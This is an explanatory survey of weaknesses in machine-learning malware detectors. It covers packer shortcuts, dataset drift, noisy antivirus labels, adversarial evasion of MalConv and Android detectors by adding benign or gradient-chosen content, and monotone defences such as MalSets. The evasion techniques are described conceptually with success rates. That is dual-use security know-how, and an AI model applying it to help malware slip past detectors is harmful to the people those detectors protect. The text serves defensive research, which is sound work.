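Packing is the best-studied source of shortcuts in malware detection. For *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues assembled 50,724 Windows programs, of which 33,681 were packed and malicious, 12,647 were packed and benign, and 4,396 were unpacked and benign. They then repacked the programs with nine widely available packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. Their classifiers used static features, which are computed without running the program. The results below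 are for a random forest, but other methods, including a neural network, showed similar patterns.

One classifier was trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs. Its false-positive rate was 2.64% on new files of the same two kinds, but 23.40% on packed benign programs.

In a harsher test, four of the packers appeared only on benign programs during training, and the other five only on malware. The researchers then swapped the two groups for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, while guessing would have given about 50%. The classifier had learned to recognise packers. This is very easy to do, as a classifier trained only for that task identified all nine with 99.99% precision and recall.

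Commercial products also seemed to treat packing as a sign of malware. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of these harmless files. At least five of the six products that relied on machine learning and static features flagged 553 of them.

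When the training data included benign and malicious programs packed with every packer, the classifier did much better than the researchers expected, because packers leave traces of the original program. But these traces may have nothing to do with the program's behaviour. One of the most useful features was the amount of initialised data declared in the file's header. Malware tended to have larger values than benign programs with five of the packers, but the same malware had smaller values with three others.

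Later work supports both halves of this finding. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) tested static classifiers on malware from a commercial feed and did not find a strong link between packing and errors, though it warns that newer packers could target such classifiers. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) trained a classifier only on packed files, half of them benign, so packing could not distinguish the classes. The most influential features were still text strings and byte patterns from digital certificates, which occurred mainly in benign files. A byte pattern typical of certificates is much weaker evidence of who published a program than a valid signature, because the pattern doesn't show that the signature is valid.

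### Shortcuts in network traffic and file headers

Network datasets are especially likely to contain shortcuts because researchers often generate the attacks themselves, on a few machines with fixed settings. Jacobs and colleagues re-examined published classifiers by fitting a small decision tree to each classifier's predictions and checking which features the tree used.

A neural network that distinguished traffic inside a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic failed in an unusually clear way, though it was not a test for malice. The network read the first 784 bytes of each recording, and a decision tree using only three of those bytes reproduced all its outputs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same position in the file held different kinds of information in the two classes. Changing the three bytes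 did not hurt the network's performance, because it had other shortcuts. When the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, the network did little better than random guessing, and its F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.398.

An intrusion detector with 4,480 features, most of them single bits from packet headers, had an F1 of 0.999 on the dataset that also contained the Heartbleed attacks. It relied heavily on the time-to-live field, a counter that the sending computer sets and each router lowers by one. In this dataset all the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so the counter indicated where a packet had come from. The researchers removed this field and other prominent ones, retraining each time, until only some optional header fields remained, and the F1 was still 0.990.

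They then tried the original detector on traffic from their own campus. Its average F1 was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The labels for this traffic came from Suricata, a conventional intrusion detection system, and flows that raised no alert counted as benign. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be Suricata's, but hardly enough to explain the whole drop.

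Malware detectors that read raw bytes can find shortcuts without anyone choosing features for them. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, studied MalConv, a neural network that takes a Windows program's bytes as input. To find out which bytes mattered, they used integrated gradients, which assigns each input value xᵢ a contribution:

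IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output and x′ is a neutral baseline, in this case an empty file. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real file. A very confident score looks insensitive to every input value, but averaging avoids this problem because the line also passes through points where the network's confidence is low. The contributions of all the values add up to the difference between the outputs for the file and the baseline.

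The file header fields influenced MalConv's verdict more than the other parts of the program, including the code, which also had a large influence. Some influential bytes were in a part of the header that modern versions of Windows mostly ignore. Demetrio and colleagues then changed only the headers of 60 malware files, and MalConv missed 52 of them. The sample is small, and an analyst could easily undo the changes, but the result confirms that the bytes with large contributions drove the verdict, which an attribution method alone cannot establish.

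### What time-ordered testing changed

In 2018, published Android malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such results were inflated, partly because researchers had divided old and new apps at random between the training and test data. A detector tested this way has been trained on some apps that are newer than those in its test. New malware is often a variant of an existing family, and a random division will probably put some members of each family in the training data. After deployment, a detector also has to classify malware from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

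The 2024 paper by Kan and colleagues extends this work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. It compares Drebin, a linear detector, with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. When the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, the F1 scores were 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

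Deep learning therefore gave no protection here, although the team's earlier work had suggested it might. The drop also varies by file type. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android numbers are a poor guide to how quickly a detector in another field will degrade.

The benign apps in a dataset also need to come from the same period as the malware. If the malware is older, a detector can tell the two apart by whether an app uses recently introduced Android functions. This is also a shortcut, and it exists only because of how the dataset was assembled.

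Recent tests are easier because they let the detector keep learning, but the scores remain low. Every month, Herzog and colleagues gave each detector the correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least confident about. Over the 30 test months, Drebin had an F1 of 0.305 and DeepDrebin 0.375. The best of the twelve existing detectors, from 2026, reached 0.436. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kan and colleagues, because the apps and the labelling rules differ.

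Unseen strings can't fully explain such low scores. The vocabulary covered nearly the same share of a typical app's strings in the test period as in the training year, so part of the problem must lie in how well the known strings indicated whether an app was malicious.

### Labels from antivirus votes

All these measurements depend on knowing which files are malicious. Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of programs by hand, so researchers usually count how many antivirus products on VirusTotal flag each file and label it malicious if the count reaches a chosen cut-off.

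Studies use different cut-offs for labeling apps. Kan and colleagues treated an app as benign if no product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 9% of the collection they drew from. Herzog and colleagues required two detections to call an app malware, so an app with three detections is malware in their study and absent from the other. Leaving out disputed apps probably also makes a test easier than deployment, where a detector has to judge those apps too.

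Votes can also pass one detector's mistakes on to the next, which Aghakhani and colleagues call dataset pollution. If antivirus products flag packed benign programs, researchers who rely on their votes will label those programs as malware. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat packing as malicious, and a test set labelled the same way won't reveal the error. The 564 harmless Windows programs would all have counted as malware under either of the cut-offs above.

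To avoid this, Aghakhani and colleagues compared labels from several sources, including a commercial sandbox that ran each program, and discarded 4,113 of the 85,984 files because the sources disagreed on them. For the files that came from the EMBER dataset, the other sources confirmed all but 0.5% of the benign labels and all but 3.1% of the malware labels. Labels that the sources agree on can still be wrong, since different products can share a bias.

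Labelling errors of this size matter most at the low false-positive rates that security products need. Suppose 0.5% of the files labelled benign in a test set are really malware. A perfect detector would flag them all and so have a measured false-positive rate of 0.5%, five times the maximum of 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues say a product can tolerate. A test on this data could not show that a detector met the requirement.

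### Would more data help?

Adding more examples of the same kind does little to fix any of these failures. Jacobs and colleagues balanced their training data by repeating the rare attacks, which gave the classifier many more Heartbleed examples but none in which the connection closed. More recordings from the same laboratory would have strengthened the link between attacks and the time-to-live field.

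Changing the training examples can reduce errors considerably. When the training data for Aghakhani and colleagues' classifier contained no packed benign programs, it flagged 99.76% of the packed benign programs in one test. The rate fell to 16.03% as their share of the benign training data rose to 100%. However, in a parallel experiment with programs as they occur in the wild, the false-positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as packed programs replaced unpacked ones in a training set of fixed size.

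The improvement also didn't extend reliably to packers missing from the training data. The researchers left one packer at a time out of training and tested on files from that packer. For six of the nine, the false-positive rate stayed between about 5% and 17%. For the other three, it was 44%, 47% and 83%. The 83% rate was for a packer that strips out version information, which the classifier had learned to rely on because other packers usually keep it. A classifier trained on all nine packers still missed 41.84% of packed malware found in the wild, where malware authors often write their own packers.

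Better data collection can remove a known shortcut, but another may take its place. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes models that relied on the time-to-live field because almost all the machines producing benign traffic had the same value. After the researchers changed how they collected the data, the models relied instead on a field describing how much data a connection could initially accept. After another round of changes, the decision trees showed no obvious shortcut. That is encouraging, but a shortcut spread over many features might not show up in a small tree.

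The right training examples for a new malware campaign may not exist yet. Developers can generate variants, but Rullo argues that variants designed to evade a detector tend to cluster near its decision boundary and may lack variety. This method also requires a detector that is already well trained. Rullo's alternative creates artificial points in the detector's internal representation rather than working files. This improved detection of unseen variants in his experiments, but researchers cannot run the points to check that they correspond to possible malware.

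Sometimes the features don't show whether a program is malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. Their classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the malware in their collection tended to be smaller than the benign programs. When they removed file size and a related measure of randomness, and reselected the remaining features on balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%. No amount of training data would improve on that, and the only remedy is to use other information, such as the program's behavior when it runs.

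### Telling drift from evasion

Drift and evasion can look the same to a detector's operator, who sees only that the detector has started to miss malware. Their causes also overlap. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists both malware evolution and adversarial obfuscation as drivers of drift. Malware authors change their programs for many reasons, including to avoid detection.

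Natural drift and evasion differ in whether the change depends on the classifier. Natural drift would have happened anyway, so its effect on a particular detector is partly luck. In evasion, the attacker chooses changes because they lower the score of that detector or a surrogate. The new Heartbleed attacks count as natural drift in this sense, even though researchers produced them on purpose, because they were ordinary variations that any attacker might have used without knowing that a classifier existed.

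Laboratory experiments suggest that keeping a detector accurate as apps change does little to protect it from evasion, and vice versa. McFadden and colleagues followed Android malware detectors over three years. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps gave the best performance on unaltered apps, with an average F1 of 0.498. But the white-box attack still evaded the updated detectors 98.2% of the time and the black-box attack 88.5%, even though neither attack had changed since its own training period. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled altered malware to the training data, cut the attacks' success to almost nothing, but the average F1 was only 0.295.

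The gap is similar for Windows malware. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) evaded a detector built to cope with drift in every attempt when they altered its input features directly, but in 13% of attempts when they altered real files.

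## Weaknesses that come from the model's architecture

A classifier's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that turns features into a score, affects how easily an attacker can fool it, regardless of its training data. It determines whether added content can cancel or outweigh malicious evidence, and which parts of a file never influence the score. Much depends on pooling, the step that combines many local signals into one, usually by summing them or keeping the largest.

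### Summing and averaging

As described earlier, a linear detector and the first layer of a simple neural network both add up learned weights, so benign features can cancel malicious evidence. DeepDrebin, for example, stores 200 learned numbers for each string in its fixed vocabulary. For an app that contains the set of known strings S, the first layer computes

r = Σ wₛ, summed over every string s in S

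where wₛ is the list of 200 numbers for string s. When Herzog and colleagues rebuilt trained DeepDrebin models as explicit sum-pooling models, the results were identical.

The network then adds a constant to each of the 200 totals, or channels, and sets any negative result to zero. Some channels tend to raise the malware score as they grow, and others tend to lower it. Added benign content can therefore help an attacker by pushing a score-raising channel down to zero (cancellation) or by building up a score-lowering channel through many small contributions (accumulation). Both happened when Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin with full knowledge of the model, and all 109 malicious apps evaded detection. On average, the share of apps in which a score-raising channel was active fell from 28% before the attack to 13% after it, while the share for a score-lowering channel rose from 18%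 to 29%.

Proportions are also easy to dilute. If 1,000 of a file's 10,000 bytes have a suspicious value, that value makes up 10% of the file, and adding 90,000 other bytes reduces its share to 1%. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) criticises some of the EMBER features for this reason. An attacker may find it hard to remove readable text from a program, but can easily change the byte proportions by adding more text.

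*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar weakness in networks with separate benign and malicious outputs. The final probability depends on the difference between the outputs, so an attacker can lower the probability of "malicious" by raising only the benign output.

Classifiers that don't use these sums can still be evaded. Tree ensembles test individual features instead of adding up a learned list of numbers for each string, but in Herzog and colleagues' test, a white-box attack that only added content evaded all three ordinary tree ensembles 100% of the time.

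### How MalConv reads a program

Raff, Barker and colleagues designed MalConv to classify Windows programs from their bytes, without hand-made features (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017). The network, whose reliance on file headers was discussed earlier, uses max pooling instead of summing.

The network takes in about the first 2 MB of a file. It cuts off anything beyond that and fills up shorter files with a special padding symbol. Next, it replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, because a byte's value is a code and not a quantity: byte 200 is not "more" of anything than byte 100. It then divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes, which do not overlap. Each of 128 filters, which are learned pattern detectors, computes a value for every block. For each filter, the network keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the file:

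rⱼ = the largest value of filter j over all blocks

The final layers turn these 128 numbers into a score.

Raff and colleagues chose this design because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order. The header contains pointers to the other parts, so someone can rearrange those parts without changing what the program does. A detector that checked for malicious code only in a fixed position would miss the same code elsewhere. They used the largest value rather than the average because many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging over thousands of blocks would almost erase them. Networks with up to 13 convolutional layers performed worse. After training on about two million programs, MalConv had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) of 94.0% on one test set and 90.9% on another.

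The design leaves out most of each large file. It has 128 filters, so at most 128 of the 4,195 blocks in a 2 MB program can supply a value that reaches the final layers. Content past the 2 MB limit has no effect. *Bytes to Threats* describes later designs that relax this limit and process much longer files with a constant amount of memory.

### Attacks on MalConv in 2018

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, tested whether attacks that worked on small research models would also work on a model trained at commercial scale. They trained MalConv on 12.5 million programs, 2.2 million of them malicious, and compared it with a published version trained on EMBER and one they trained on only 8,598 programs. For each model, they picked 400 malicious files it had classified correctly and added up to 10,000 bytes that did not affect how the programs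 ran. The table shows the share of files that evaded each model with the full 10,000 bytes.

| Added content | Smallest training set | EMBER | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bytes copied from benign programs | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Bytes chosen using the model's gradient | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The random additions show that making a file longer was not enough to fool MalConv. An earlier study reported success rates of up to 15% for random additions, but Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce this. The gradient-guided result is striking because 10,000 bytes fill only about 20 of the 4,195 possible blocks.

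Suciu and colleagues attribute the weakness to MalConv's disregard for position. Pooling passes only the largest value from each of the 128 filters to the final layers, without its location, so a strong signal from unused bytes at the end of a file counts as much as one from working code. This helps MalConv recognise rearranged malware, but it also lets irrelevant content influence the score.

The model with the most training data was the easiest to evade with gradient-guided additions, although it was much more accurate than the smallest one on ordinary files (89% against 73%). The researchers attribute this to the attack computing the gradient only once and then changing all the added bytes together. They argue that a model trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, so a single gradient better indicates how a whole run of bytes should change. The smallest model had overfitted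 its few training files, and its gradient was less useful.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They expected an attack that recomputed the gradient after each byte to succeed more often. The 1% figure may therefore reflect a weak attack and is poor evidence that a detector trained on less data is safer. That model was also the most easily fooled by bytes copied from benign programs.

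The attack transferred very poorly between the models. At most 2 of 400 files altered to attack either the EMBER model or the largest model also evaded the other. This differs from the results for PDFrate, but the experiment tested only this one-step attack.

Fleshman and colleagues later evaded another MalConv model on 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files by allowing larger additions. The attack failed on the remaining 4.6% because their scores were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, where the gradient is zero, and the attack needs a nonzero gradient to work.

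### When a larger signal lowers the score

Adding content to a malicious file can lower its maliciousness score because the layers after max pooling can give some channels negative weights. Max pooling keeps each channel's largest value, so additions can't remove the malicious evidence already in the file, but they can raise the values of negatively weighted channels.

Consider a detector with just two channels, M for malicious evidence and B for benign evidence, and the logit

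z = M − B − 1.5

Suppose a malicious file has M = 4.0 and no benign evidence, and an attacker adds content that affects only B. The table shows the results when the detector pools B by summing and when it keeps the largest value.

| Added content | B if summed | Score | B if largest value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.924 |
| Six benign signals of 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.378 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
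| One benign signal of 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.378 | 3.0 | 0.378 |

Max pooling prevents weak signals from adding up, but a single strong signal still lowers the file's score below the 0.5 threshold (M is 4.0 in every row). This fits the 2018 results, where random bytes did not work but bytes chosen to produce a strong response often did.

MalConv uses benign evidence in this way. Raff and colleagues examined its output for 224 programs and counted 26,232 regions that pointed towards "malicious" and 19,290 towards "benign". If the detector in the example could not give B a negative weight, neither kind of addition would lower the score.

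### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier is one whose malware score can never fall when features are added. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, state the condition as follows:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x ≤ x′ means that every feature in x′ is at least as large as the same feature in x. If an attacker can increase features but not decrease them, a file that scores at or above the threshold will stay there, however much the attacker adds and however well the attacker knows the model. Many defences borrowed from image recognition protect only against small changes, which is not enough here because malware can grow a great deal and still work.

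In a linear detector, the condition simply requires that no weight be negative. The constant b must then be negative, or the detector would call everything malicious. At a threshold of 0.5, a file counts as malicious if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|

When weights must be non-negative, training pushes the weights of benign features to zero. Fleshman and colleagues note that these features still affect the choice of the bias term b during training, but have no effect when the model classifies a new file. They extend the constraint to deep networks by keeping the weights in every layer non-negative. This does not work with the two-output design, because a two-output network with non-negative weights can be rewritten as an unconstrained one.

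The features must also satisfy the condition. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an earlier malware detector to determine which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept imports because malware can easily import an extra library function but may break if it removes one it uses. They dropped network addresses, which attackers can change at will. They also redesigned some features. For example, an attacker could turn off the entry for one packer by switching to another, so they replaced the separate packer entries with a single entry for whether the program was packed at all.

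Incer and colleagues' use of digital signatures depends on an assumption that may not always hold. They reasoned that anyone can strip a signature from a program, but that malware authors can't get one from a trusted company. They therefore counted the absence of a trusted signature as evidence of malice, and trusted only well-known signers with no malware in the training data. In 2019, however, Microsoft described several malware families that carried trusted certificates, in many cases because attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. If an attacker obtains a signature on the trusted list, the feature changes in the direction that the guarantee assumes is impossible. Microsoft's own monotone models do not use certificates.

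Gimenez and colleagues generalize the argument to any given set of techniques for changing a program. If those techniques can never lower a feature, and raising features never lowers the score, the attacker cannot use them to evade the detector. The researchers also show that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one that works on suitably processed features. The proof builds those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it does not give developers a way to find such a detector. But it shows why the choice of features matters so much. For example, if an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent one, the count of the first function falls, while a combined count of both stays the same.

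The same reasoning applies to detectors that watch programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) describes a model in which new lines in a program's activity log can raise the malware score but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore cannot hide earlier malicious activity, and a product can act as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

### A guarantee that failed in MalConv

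Fleshman and colleagues retrained MalConv with non-negative weights, and the evasion rate fell from 95.4% to 0.6%. In theory it should have fallen to zero. They traced the remaining evasions to the padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than benign ones and so had more padding, which the network had learned to treat as a weak sign of malware. Adding content to a small file replaced some of the padding, which removed some of the evidence of malware even though the attacker had removed nothing from the program.

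*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded this version of MalConv by adding content, and it identifies a more basic problem. The step that replaces each byte with eight numbers does not follow any order, so exchanging one symbol for another can lower some of the values even if all those numbers and all the later weights are non-negative. Adding content to a file therefore does not necessarily increase the numbers that the network receives.

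Requiring non-negative weights worked as intended on simpler models. Fleshman and colleagues trained an ordinary linear detector on short byte sequences, and adding the 41 most benign sequences to a file was enough to evade it every time. No such attack succeeded when the weights were non-negative. The constraint also protected spam filters. An attacker with full knowledge of the ordinary filter needed to add only seven words typical of legitimate email to get every spam message through on one collection of emails, and only four on another. Adding such words had no effect on the constrained filters.

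### What monotonicity costs

A monotone classifier cannot use any evidence that a file is benign, so it usually makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. The accuracy of Fleshman and colleagues' MalConv fell from 94.1% to 89.4%. On the two email collections, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% and from 99.7% to 93.6%.

The drop in detection can be much larger. *Multi-view Representation Learning from Malware to Defend Against Adversarial Variants* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested both versions of MalConv on 6,770 files. The ordinary version caught 83% of the malware and the constrained one caught 33%. In Fleshman and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 97% and 89%. The two studies used different files, so their figures are not directly comparable.

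Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained classifiers at five points in time and tested each on the scans that came next. Averaged over the five tests, an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone classifier detected 61.9% at 1.0%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It reflects both monotonicity and a smaller feature set, because the monotone classifier used only about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

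Running both classifiers together recovered most of the loss. The combined system flagged a program if either classifier did, and it caught 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware, and attackers could not hide those programs by adding to them. Only the ordinary classifier caught the remaining 17%, so an attacker might still evade detection in those cases.

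Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018, running monotone models alongside its ordinary ones. The monotone models detected less malware overall, but one of them alone blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft feeds the outputs of its classifiers into a further model instead of flagging a file whenever any one classifier does. The guarantee therefore covers the final verdict only if the further model cannot override a monotone classifier's detection.

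### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues published MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware, in November 2026. Their aim was to keep the guarantee while losing less accuracy. MalSets processes an app in four steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each string extracted from the app into 3,072 numbers, including strings that never occurred in training.
2. A small neural network converts the numbers for each string into 200 non-negative values, one for each channel.
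3. Pooling keeps the largest value in each channel across all the app's strings.
4. A linear layer with non-negative weights combines the 200 results into a logit.

If φⱼ(s) is the value of string s in channel j, then

rⱼ(S) = the largest φⱼ(s) over all strings s in S

z = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀ + b, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

When an attacker adds a set of strings A, each channel's value becomes the larger of rⱼ(S) and rⱼ(A), so it cannot decrease. The weights are all nonnegative, so the logit cannot decrease either.

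The first two steps need no monotonicity constraint because they process each string separately, so a new string does not change the values for existing ones. MalSets therefore needs fewer constraints than a conventional network. To make DeepDrebin monotone, Herzog and colleagues had to constrain every layer, which reduced its F1 from 0.375 to 0.131. Constraining only its output layer reduced F1 to 0.175 and gave no protection against the white-box attack, because additions could still cancel evidence in the first layer.

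The researchers tested MalSets on the Google Play apps described earlier, with the same monthly updates and 30-month test period. They simulated five kinds of attack that added as many as 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. They adapted the white-box attack to max pooling so that it could rank the possible additions exactly. The last column of the table gives the average evasion rate for the non-monotone detectors they tested.

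| Attack | How it chose additions | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random, without knowing the detector's features | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random, from additions that change features the detector reads | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping only additions that lowered the score | 89.5% |
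| White-box | By choosing the addition that lowered the score most | 96.4% |

None of the five evaded MalSets or the other monotone detectors, which was expected because the proof covers any number of additions. The experiment mainly confirms that the implementation matches the proof, which it did not for MalConv.

Herzog and colleagues also trained versions with different combinations of pooling and final layer, which separates the effects of the two. All four versions below read every string in an app.

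| Pooling | Final layer | F1 without attack | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Ordinary | 0.378 | 100.0% |
| Largest value | Ordinary | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| Sum | Monotone | 0.363 | 0% |
| Largest value (MalSets) | Monotone | 0.384 | 0% |

Largest-value pooling improved accuracy, but the final layer determined whether the attack evaded detection almost every time or never. In the second version, the attack could not lower any channel, but it succeeded by raising those with negative weights, as in the two-channel example. The third version shows that even summing is safe if each string contributes only non-negative values and the final layer is monotone. MalConv and MalSets can therefore use the same kind of pooling but respond completely differently to added content.

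MalSets' guarantee still lowers its F1 without attacks by 20% compared with an otherwise identical version that has an ordinary final layer. It did better than ten of the twelve existing detectors tested, but its lead over an ordinary random forest, which had an F1 of 0.383, was negligible. The best earlier monotone design, a set of decision trees similar to that of Incer and colleagues, reached only 0.239. MalSets' confidence was also a less reliable guide to its mistakes than the unconstrained version's, which is a drawback for any product with a review band.

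Part of the improvement over earlier monotone detectors comes from reading every string. If a benign app contains all the features that a monotone detector uses from a piece of malware, plus others, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also raising a false alarm. This was true of 32% of the malware when the vocabulary was limited to 10,000 strings, and 3% when all strings were included.

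MalSets' advantage over an ordinary detector also depends on how well the operator can respond to attacks. In another experiment, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the 400 apps labelled each month could include altered ones. The unconstrained version learned from them and reached an F1 of 0.367, close to MalSets' 0.384, although the attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time. When the attacker changed the apps further to make them less likely to be chosen for labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 0.303, while MalSets' stayed at 0.384.

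All of this applies only to attackers who add content, because the proof assumes that every string extracted from the original app is still there after the change. Removing strings breaks that assumption, and so does obfuscation, which disguises code or names so that the extractor no longer finds the original strings. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can do both, but exclude these methods from the study. Removing benign strings would not help an attacker, since MalSets does not count them as evidence that an app is benign. Removing malicious strings without breaking the malware is harder, and the researchers describe it as an open problem.

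MalSets was tested only on Android apps, where every feature in the standard list records whether a particular string is present. Windows detectors record imported functions the same way, as present or absent, but they also use byte histograms and header values, which an attacker can raise or lower.

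## Weaknesses that come from development and deployment

MalSets' guarantee depends on the software that extracts an app's strings, which isn't part of the learned model. The developers of every classifier similarly assume that the surrounding code is correct, that the features reflect what a program does, and that their tests predict how well the classifier will work. They also decide who can see the scores and what the product does when the model gives no answer.

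### What the extractor reads

Most malware detectors classify a program from a description of it, and that description can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. For example, an Android app can declare a permission that it never uses. This changes one entry in the description from "no" to "yes", but the app runs exactly as before. Šrndić and Laskov exploited the same weakness to lower PDFrate's scores by adding content that PDF viewers ignore.

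An extractor can also discard information the classifier needs. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that is meant to find flaws in source code, such as copying more data into a buffer (a reserved block of memory) than it can hold. Other software first cuts each piece of code to 50 words and symbols and replaces numbers with generic labels. In one example, this removed the size of the buffer and the length of the text to be copied into it. Nobody could tell from what remained whether the text would fit, so training could not teach the network to judge such cases.

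Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the extractor as a function φ that turns a real object z into a list of features x:

φ(z) = x

In most security tasks this function has no inverse, because different objects can produce the same list and some lists match no object. A malicious program and a harmless one may therefore look identical to the detector.

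### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack has to meet if it is to work on real objects.

- **Available transformations:** the attacker must be able to make the change. Anyone can set a pixel to any value from 0 to 255, but someone altering a program may be able to add code safely and unable to remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered object must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results.
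- **Plausibility:** the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and some researchers have asked experts to judge the results.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive ordinary cleaning that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Several well-known attacks have practical flaws. Grosse and colleagues added entries to the Android manifest that left the apps working, but a check for unused permissions could expose the additions. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that another Android attack often changed what the apps did, which might explain why many of the altered apps failed.

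The last condition depends on the product as much as on the attack. If a detector never checks for unused permissions, an attacker can use them in an attack. The condition still helps defenders identify simple checks that would defeat some attacks before the file reaches the classifier.

Researchers still use the four conditions. In 2026, McFadden and colleagues adopted them for attacks that add code from benign apps. They consider such code plausible by construction because it comes from real apps. This is a weaker standard than inspection by a person, because a fragment that looks genuine by itself can still seem out of place in the app it was added to.

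### From a list of numbers back to a file

Suppose an attacker has worked out the best change to a malicious file's features, δ*. Producing a file with exactly those features may be impossible, because real changes bring others with them. For example, a call to a new function needs valid parameters and any code on which the function depends. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features, η. If T(z) is the altered file, then

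φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can raise the score as well as lower it. In the linear detector described earlier, six benign features lowered the logit from 2.5 to −0.5, for a score of 0.378. If the code needed for those features also added two suspicious ones worth 0.4 each, the logit would be 0.3 and the score 0.574. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the real file even though the feature vector with only the six benign changes evades it.

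Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working file can evade a detector only if a feature-space attack exists within the permitted changes. The converse needs a much stronger assumption, that the attacker can turn every permitted change to the features into a real file. This assumption roughly holds for images, where each pixel can change independently, but generally not for programs.

A success rate measured in feature space can therefore be far too high, as it was for the attacks on Li and colleagues' drift-adaptive Windows detector. It can also be too low. Grosse and colleagues limited the number of additions per app, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such limits matter less for real software.

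The difficulty of making real files does not protect a detector for long either. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered apps by adding code from benign ones. These evaded both Drebin and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Each app took a few minutes to make on average. The attacker knew everything about the detector, but later attacks on real Android apps, including REPLICANT, have succeeded using only the labels the detector outputs.

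### Mistakes in evaluation

Developers may not notice these weaknesses if their tests are unrealistic. Arp and colleagues listed ten common mistakes in security research that uses machine learning, and looked for them in 30 papers published over ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. The table shows the seven mistakes for which they report the share of papers affected. Some of these shares include papers that had partly dealt with the problem, and the others exclude them.

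| Mistake | What goes wrong | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 90%, at least partly |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 73%, at least partly |
| Unsuitable performance measures | The reported figures hide what matters in use, such as false alarms | Over 50%, at least partly |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system, or discusses its limits, under realistic conditions | Over 50%, at least partly |
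| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attackers who target the classifier | Over 50%, at least partly |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20%, fully |
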